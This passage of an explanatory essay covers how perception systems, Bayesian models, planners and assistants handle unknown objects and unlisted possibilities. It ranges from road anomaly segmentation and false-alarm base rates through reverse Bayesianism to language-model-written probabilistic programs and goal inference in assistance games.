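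The comparison is fairer when both detectors draw the same number of boxes. In one test, an earlier detector called OrthogonalDet drew an average of 53 "unknown" boxes per image and found 23% of the unknown objects. With the same number of boxes, NEST found 37%. Even so, a car could not treat 53 boxes in every image as possible hazards.

NEST also places each unknown object in a broad group, such as "animal" or "vehicle". The group could help predict how the object will move, unlike the Tempe car's label "other". On the benchmark designed for grouping, NEST found and correctly grouped about 27% of all unknown objects in the last test stage that had unknown classes.

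### Anomaly segmentation on roads

Anomaly segmentation gives every pixel of a road scene a novelty score, so it can outline an object that belongs to no known class. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) uses two existing image networks to compute features for each small patch of the image. For 19 known classes, such as road, car and person, it learns a probability density over these features. A patch is suspicious if its density is low under all the classes together. In effect, the threshold on this density replaces the unknown density of a catch-all for everything else. The modeller can choose the threshold by testing the detector on example scenes, but the right value for new kinds of object remains uncertain.

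SAFe then uses SAM3, a general program for outlining objects, to divide the image into regions, and averages the scores within each region. It also uses SAM3 to find road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest possible novelty score. This removes many false alarms, such as those caused by drawings on the road, but SAFe would miss an obstacle that SAM3 mislabels as road.

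The table shows how many normal pixels SAFe flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

| Benchmark | Normal pixels flagged |
|---|---|
| SMIYC ObstacleTrack (small obstacles on the road) | 0.04% |
| ISSU Road Obstacle | 1.5–4.8% |
| SMIYC AnomalyTrack (anomalies anywhere in the scene) | 4.1% |
| ISSU Road Anomaly | 17–20% |
| PANIC | 23% |

The PANIC figure is the best of the three methods compared, and the next best flagged 35%. The near-perfect result on small obstacles is therefore weak evidence of performance elsewhere. Other methods also do very well on particular data. For example, *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 0.06% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, another test with small objects on the road.

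SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one image. A car travelling at 44 miles per hour, like the one in Tempe, would cover about 150 metres in that time.

### Why most alarms are false

Unknown objects are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows an unknown object, and the detector performs as well as GHOST did on its easiest collection.

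| | Images | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown object | 100 | 74% | 74 |
| Known object | 99,900 | 5% | 4,995 |

Only 74 of the 5,069 alarms, about 1.5%, are real. For half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.07%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more unknown objects.

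The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. If missing an object is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, responding is worthwhile whenever the probability of a real object is above about 0.1%, so an alarm that is right 1.5% of the time is still useful. Such an alarm may justify slowing down slightly, but not braking hard 5,000 times for 74 real objects, because hard braking is itself dangerous. Uber's one-second braking delay was a response to this problem.

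An oddly painted truck looks odd in every image, so errors in successive images are not independent. If they were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would cut the false-alarm rate to 0.25% and the detection rate to 55%, and about 18% of the remaining alarms would be real. The actual gain would be smaller.

For anomaly segmentation, the same problem appears within a single image. A 1,024-by-2,048 image has about two million pixels, and 0.04% of them is more than 800, twice the area of a 20-by-20-pixel obstacle. Scattered pixels are easy to ignore, but a compact patch looks like an obstacle, so some benchmarks also count errors by object. Much of the recent progress has come from reducing false alarms on ordinary scenery. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) attributes its improvement mainly to fewer false alarms on normal background.

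### Marking space as occupied

A car can avoid an object without knowing what it is or whether it is new. An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into small cells and records which of them contain something. The benchmark in *Diffusion-Based Generative Models for 3D Occupancy Prediction in Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers an area of 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres, using 640,000 cells that are 0.4 metres on each side. It also sorts the cells into 17 categories, but a planner can steer around an occupied cell whatever its category.

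Rare objects are less of a problem for this approach. Flagging an ordinary parked car as unknown is a false alarm, but marking it as occupied space is correct. The grid can still be wrong, for instance if it treats a cloud of steam as solid or misses a thin cable.

Systems that learn to fill in the grid from camera images can also fail in unfamiliar places. *OccAny* (2026) notes that existing methods depend on labelled data from similar scenes and on knowing precisely how the cameras are mounted. Its model works without camera calibration on city scenes outside its training data, and outperformed other general-purpose models of visual geometry.

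A grid of occupied cells does not show how an object will move. In Tempe, a grid that marked the woman's position without tracking her would not have predicted that she would enter the car's lane.

Adding a novelty score to each cell would at least warn the planner not to trust its usual predictions. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) introduced this task and a method for it. With a tolerance of 1.2 metres, the method scored 65.5% at distinguishing cells containing unknown objects from other cells, on a measure where guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

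## Extending a model with new objects and concepts, and acting on it

A detector can flag an unknown object at kilometre 4, but predicting where it will go requires a model that includes it. Adding the object is easy if the model already has its type, and much harder if it doesn't.

### New objects and new types

An open-universe model can add a third helicopter by ordinary conditioning, as in the earlier example, and nobody has to change the model.

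Conditioning cannot add a balloon to a model that has no balloons, because the model assigns them no probability to update. This differs from assigning them a probability of zero, which conditioning could not raise either. Schipper (2025) explains the difference in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*. Someone who gives an event zero probability would bet everything against it, while someone unaware of the event has assigned no probability to it or to its opposite. Conditioning cannot add a variable either, so a model with no variable for wind cannot learn from data that wind matters.

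Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, observe that in standard Bayesian learning the set of possible states only shrinks. In their theory, a state specifies what consequence each available act would have, so we can count how a discovery changes the set. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to 3² = 9, including the original four. Discovering a third act instead gives 2³ = 8, because it splits each original state in two. Philosophers call the first change expansion and the second refinement. Adding balloons to the possible sources of a blip is an expansion, and distinguishing helicopters with lights from those without is a refinement.

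### Keeping the old ratios

Under Karni and Vierø's rule, reverse Bayesianism, adding new possibilities leaves the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Suppose a model gives the probabilities in the second column for the source of a blip, and the modeller then adds balloons as a possible source with probability 0.2. The old sources share the remaining 0.8 in their old proportions.

| Source | Before | After |
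|---|---|---|
| Helicopter | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Plane | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| False alarm | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Balloon | Not in the model | 0.20 |

A helicopter is still twice as probable as a plane. If the operator later learns that the source was not a balloon, ordinary conditioning divides the other three probabilities by 0.8 and restores the original column, which is how the rule got its name.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from how people should choose between bets. Suppose one bet pays £2 if the source is a helicopter and another pays £3 if it is a plane. Someone who cares only about the average payoff prefers the first, which is worth £1.20, to the second, which is worth £0.90. Neither bet pays anything if the source is a balloon, so learning about balloons gives no reason to switch. But if helicopters and planes became equally probable, the second bet would be better. Karni and Vierø's axiom rules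 out this switch, so the ratio of the two probabilities must stay fixed.

The rule does not specify how to obtain the 0.2. Karni and Vierø acknowledge this, and reply that standard Bayesian theory does not specify how to obtain priors either. That is a fair defence of their theory, but the modeller must still choose a number with little guidance, as with the catch-all hypothesis.

If the old data are still available, the modeller can recalculate the posterior with the new type included. If a balloon gets the same prior probability and range of positions as the third helicopter did earlier, one reading of 4 again gives the balloon 60%, and the helicopter at kilometre 0 drops to 40%. The odds between the two listed helicopters stay at about 22,000 to 1, as the rule requires. The modeller must not use the reading to choose the balloon's range, though, because that would count the reading twice.

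Adding new objects of a known type can satisfy the rule automatically. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) applies the rule to sampling objects never seen before. For example, suppose that under a Dirichlet process with α = 1, three of the first four draws were species A and one was species B. The next draw is A with probability 3/5, B with probability 1/5, and a new species with probability 1/5. If it is a new species C, the probabilities for the following draw are 3/6 for A and 1/6 each for B, C and another new species, so A remains three times as probable as B.

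### Which ratios should stay fixed?

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) uses two stories to raise a problem. In the first, a guest at Bob's flat hears someone singing in the shower. The guest knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord lives there too, and gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to the guest that there may be another tenant. In the second, an observer of a fair ten-pence coin toss assumes beforehand that the tails side shows a lion, then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. The table gives sensible probabilities for each story, with invented numbers for the new possibilities.

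| Possibility | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Bob is singing | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Another tenant is singing | Not considered | 0.2 |
| Heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, with a lion | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tails, with Stonehenge | Not considered | 0.2 |

In the flat example, the ratio between the landlord and Bob stays fixed, and the probability that a tenant is singing rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the coin example, the ratio between heads and tails stays fixed, and the lion becomes less probable than heads. The two examples start with the same probabilities and the same logical structure. Applying the rule to every pair of propositions does not help. "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" were equally probable before, so the rule would keep them equally probable, leaving zero probability that the other tenant is the one singing.

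Writing each story as a generative model explains the difference, because the model includes structure that the original probabilities lack. In the flat, the singer is a random draw from the residents. If another tenant exists with probability 0.6, the landlord is singing with probability 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.4. For the coin, the toss picks a side first, and the engraving only determines what that side looks like. If 40% of coins show Stonehenge, the probability of seeing it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

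Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes even towards possibilities that have not occurred to them. A first-time visitor would be mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. These attitudes help determine how the probabilities should change.

Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, tries to save the rule by splitting the process into two stages. A person first works out which new propositions correspond to which old ones, and only then extends the probabilities. In Roussos's model the person chooses the correspondence, although he argues for disturbing earlier reasoning as little as possible. This seems to me to describe what a modeller does, since someone who writes the singing example as a program has to decide at which step the new tenant enters. But it also means that the modeller does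 most of the reasoning before the rule applies.

### New possibilities that change old hypotheses

Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives cases in which the old ratios should change. In one, a woman tells her partner that she has to work late, and he then sees her enter his best friend's house. He concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He had not considered this possibility, and now that he does, an affair becomes less probable relative to an ordinary friendship.

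For example, suppose the prior probability of an affair is 0.1, and a secret visit has probability 0.5 if there is an affair and 0.01 if the two are just friends. The posterior probability of an affair is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.009), or 85%. If the possibility of a party raises the probability of a secret visit between friends to 0.11, the posterior falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.099), or 34%. The party changes the odds because it is a version of the existing "just friends" hypothesis and alters what that hypothesis predicts, whereas the balloon was a separate hypothesis and left the odds between the helicopters unchanged. Allowing the helicopter at kilometre 0 to fly would have the same effect as the party, because a reading of 4 would count less heavily against it.

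Defenders of the rule can reply that the new possibility first enters with the old ratios intact, and separate learning then changes them. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) develops a formal theory of this kind, in which reverse Bayesianism holds only if the second step has no effect. Steele and Stefánsson find the split artificial because nothing seems to prompt the second step. That objection has some force for a person lost in thought, but less for a modeller with stored data, who has an obvious reason to recalculate the posterior once the likelihoods change.

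Slight doubt about the prior can also break the rule. In Schipper's example, an agent is nearly sure that two events are equally probable, but gives a small probability to a prior in which one is twice as probable as the other. She always acts on the single most probable prior. Suppose she gives the equal-probability prior 90% and the other 10%. When she becomes aware of something new, she can extend the equal-probability prior in ten equally plausible ways, so each extension gets 9%. She can extend the other in only one way, which keeps the full 10%. She therefore switches to the other prior, and the ratio of the two events' probabilities jumps from 1 to 2. Averaging over the priors would avoid the jump, so the example is an argument against picking one best explanation.

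de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that orthodox Bayesianism can handle all this without amendment, because becoming aware of something just means drawing finer distinctions among possibilities. An urn example from Schipper fits this view. An observer gives red 1/2, blue 1/4 and "a new colour" 1/4. When a green ball appears, the last quarter splits between green and colours still unseen, and red and blue keep their probabilities. This works well if the modeller included a catch-all from the start. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, concludes that rationality constrains our response to new possibilities much less than our response to new evidence.

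### Writing a model on demand

None of these rules specifies which types or variables to add. A language model can generate candidates, because its training text covers a vast range of situations. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (Wong, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a small probabilistic program for each new situation, instead of maintaining one model of everything.

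Their test situations are short stories about sports tournaments. A typical story reports who won several matches, then asks how strong each athlete is, how hard each one tried and who would win a new match. The language model Llama-3.1-70B handles a story in stages:

1. It translates each observation and question into code. The code can refer to functions that do not exist yet, such as one that returns an athlete's strength.
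2. It writes eight descriptions of the relevant background, each with a list of variables and what they depend on. It then scores the descriptions and keeps the best.
3. It turns that description into a program in the language WebPPL, which defines the missing functions. The system accepts the program if it runs and returns answers.

The system then answers the questions by rejection sampling, which runs the program many times and keeps only the runs that reproduce the observations. This is simple but slow when the observations are improbable. If a pulled muscle has a 5% chance in each match and a story reports one in a particular match, that observation alone rules out 95% of runs.

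In one story, Kay won the first match of a tug-of-war but pulled a shoulder muscle. The resulting program gives every athlete a 5% chance of such an injury in each match, and multiplies an injured athlete's strength by 0.7 in later matches. For another story, the system created a variable for an energy drink that raised strength by 30%. A tug-of-war program written in advance would have had neither variable.

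### Comparison with people

Wong and colleagues ran three experiments. In the first, 78 people read stories that explained in detail how strength, effort and results were related. In the second, 80 people read versions that named these variables but didn't explain how they were related. For the third, 20 people invented extra details, such as the injury and the energy drink, and another 20 judged nine stories that contained them. Each participant gave five answers to every question, which showed how uncertain they were.

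The researchers compared people's answers with those from the synthesized programs and from Llama alone, which either answered directly or reasoned step by step first. Across the experiments, the programs' answers were about as close to people's answers as the answers of different groups of participants were to each other. They were closer overall than Llama's answers, with the largest advantage in the third experiment. On the biathlon stories, which appeared only in the first two experiments, the programs and Llama did about equally well. Llama sometimes gave too much weight to a surprising result. After a fast runner lost once to a slower one, it might reverse its answer about who was faster, despite all the earlier results.

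These comparisons measure how closely answers match people's, not whether they are correct. The human answers varied a lot, and the third experiment, which matters most here, was small. The researchers also dropped a diving event because it seemed to confuse participants and their answers varied widely. Llama-3.1-70B is an old model, and Wong and colleagues expected leading reasoning models to do better on their own, but also to write better programs. The experiments therefore do not show whether writing a program still helps with the strongest models of 2026.

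The programs also contained mistakes. Some descriptions defined a team's speed as the average of its rowers' speeds, but the code did not always calculate an average. More seriously, the system often failed to represent that an injury affects only later matches until the researchers supplied ready-made functions for "before" and "after" and an example of their use. It could recombine concepts from its examples but had difficulty inventing new ones.

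### When the program leaves something out

If the language model omits a relevant variable, the program has the same fault as the model with two helicopters. Suppose Kay is equally likely to be strong or weak. When healthy, Kay beats Avery 80% of the time if strong and 20% if weak. When Kay is injured, those rates fall to 20% and 5%. Kay wins the first match, gets injured, and loses the next four.

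| Program | Likelihood if Kay is strong | Likelihood if Kay is weak | Probability that Kay is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the injury | 0.8 × 0.2⁴ = 0.0013 | 0.2 × 0.8⁴ = 0.0819 | 1.5% |
| Includes the injury | 0.8 × 0.8⁴ = 0.3277 | 0.2 × 0.95⁴ = 0.1629 | 67% |

The first program assigns a probability close to 1 to Kay being weak, and each further loss raises that probability. The program runs without errors, which is the system's only test of the finished code. The language model's score for the background description might reveal the omission, but the same model wrote the description and may miss the injury both times.

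When the whole process is run several times, agreement among the resulting programs can be weak evidence that nothing is missing. Wong and colleagues generated ten programs per story and found that they tended to be too similar, partly because they stayed close to the examples in the prompt. Checking a program's predictions against data it has not seen is a better test, when such data exist.

The third experiment also made the task easier in an important way, because the stories mentioned the injury and the energy drink. The system had to work out how a stated fact affected the results, but it did not have to infer from a run of surprising losses that something unmentioned was wrong. That inference would be closer to the problem of an unknown object on the road.

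### Planning with objects nobody has listed

A robot also has to decide what to do about objects it may not know of. The standard framework for such decisions is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, how they change the state, what the agent observes, and a reward for each state. The agent cannot see the state directly, so it chooses actions based on its belief, a probability distribution over states.

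An ordinary POMDP for a shopping assistant must list every item the shop might stock. *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) removed this requirement by extending an open-universe modelling language to decision problems. The assistant's belief can then cover how many items there are as well as what each is like.

Acting on a model, unlike inference alone, requires a way to pick out objects in the real world. In a possible world with three cups, the cups may be numbered 1, 2 and 3, but a robot cannot carry out the instruction "pick up cup 3". The number exists only inside the model, and cup 3 may be red in one possible world and blue in another. The robot can pick up "the object that produced detection 12", because its camera supplies that detection and a position to reach for. But detections 12 and 13 may come from the same cup, in which case a plan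 to pick up both objects would fail at the second step. The robot therefore has to keep track of this identity uncertainty while it acts.

Observations need the same care. If the modeled camera reported "cup 3 is visible", the robot would learn which cup it was seeing, information that a real camera does not provide. Srivastava and colleagues define the language so that a specification provably matches what the agent's sensors and actuators can do. They also adapt a standard planning algorithm, point-based value iteration, which works out good actions for a sample of beliefs instead of every possible one. Their planner can handle a robot seeing a new object and picking it up, which earlier planners could not represent.

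### When looking is worth the cost

Suppose a robot needs a mug and knows of none nearby. It can open a cupboard, which takes one minute, or fetch a mug from another floor, which takes ten. Opening the cupboard is worthwhile if it has more than a 10% chance of containing a mug, because the robot then saves, on average, more than the minute it spends looking.

The robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the kitchen being stocked. If it is stocked, each cupboard independently has a 50% chance of containing a mug. Otherwise, the kitchen has no mugs. Each cupboard the robot finds empty lowers the probability that the kitchen is stocked.

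| Empty cupboards so far | Probability that the kitchen is stocked | Chance of a mug in the next cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 30% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 21% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.16 | 8% |

The robot should therefore open at most three cupboards and then go to the other floor. This plan takes seven minutes on average, compared with ten for going there immediately.

A closed-universe robot whose list contains no mugs in the kitchen would never open a cupboard to look for one, because it gives no probability to finding a mug, and so it would never discover its mistake. In a tracking problem, the data usually arrive regardless of the model's assumptions, but here a model that omits an object can prevent the robot from collecting the evidence needed to correct the model.

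The calculation works only if someone has defined a type for whatever the robot is looking for. For things that nobody has described, a designer can instead give the robot a small reward for exploring unfamiliar places.

### A robot arm that updates its list of goals

People's goals, like objects, are hard to list in advance. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what the person wants and helps with the movement. Most such systems choose from a fixed set of goals. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats each possible goal as a particle in a particle filter and uses a language model to keep revising the set. For example, once the person has opened the oven, the language model might add "put food in the oven".

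Joystick movements determine the weights. Suppose "open the oven" and "clean the plate" start with weights of 0.5 each, and the person pushes the joystick in a direction that has probability 0.6 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second. The weight of "open the oven" rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.05), or 86%. The robot then blends its own movement for that goal with the person's, using

movement = α × (robot's movement) + (1 − α) × (person's movement),

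where α is a number between 0 and 1. A lower α gives the person more control.

The weights always add up to 1, so one of them can be high even if every goal on the list is wrong. Fu and colleagues therefore check how well the person's movements fit each goal, and the robot returns full control to the person if the movements fit none. This is a practical catch-all that needs no probability for goals nobody has described. It can still miss an unlisted goal that begins with the same movements as a listed one. For example, someone reaching for a sponge to wipe the table moves much like someone reaching for it to clean a plate.

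In a modest test, with 12 people doing tasks at a table, the method reduced the time they spent steering the arm and increased their satisfaction, compared with existing shared-autonomy methods. The language model also writes the code for each movement, and this code was imperfect, so people had to correct fine details. Mistakes matter less than they would in a fully automatic system because the person stays in control.

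### Assistants in conversation

*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) applies the open-universe idea to conversation. It starts from assistance games, in which a person knows the goal and a machine has to infer it while helping. The usual version assumes a single, fixed goal from a set known in advance. In an open-universe assistance game, the person has a changing set of goals, and the reward is the number of current goals the machine satisfies. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", refine it to "vanilla cake for 12", and add "no dairy" when the assistant asks a question.

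Exact inference over every goal that a sentence could express is impossible in practice. Ma and colleagues' method, GOOD, instead uses a language model to propose sets of goals, remove unlikely ones and compare the rest in pairs. The more plausible set in a pair gets two win points, and the other gets two loss points. If both are equally plausible, each gets one win point, and if both are equally implausible, each gets one loss point. A set's score is the fraction of its points that are win points, so a set with six win points and two loss points scores 0.75.

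In tests on shopping, simulated household tasks and coding, GOOD matched users' preferences better than methods that did not track goals explicitly. However, language models simulated the users and judged the results, with human evaluations as a check on the judgments. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the method is optimal or converges to the right answer.

A score of 0.75 measures how a set of goals compares with the others on the list, not the probability that those are the user's goals. A poor set can score highly if the others are worse. If nobody has mentioned an allergy and the language model does not include it in any set, comparing the sets will not reveal it.

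The assistant can ask, though, and it can use the cupboard calculation to decide when to. If an unsuitable cake is ten times as bad for the user as having to answer a question, asking about dairy is worthwhile when it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a mistake. This calculation works only for possibilities the assistant has already thought of. A more open question, such as "Is there anything else I should know?", lets the user supply a goal that is missing from the assistant's list.
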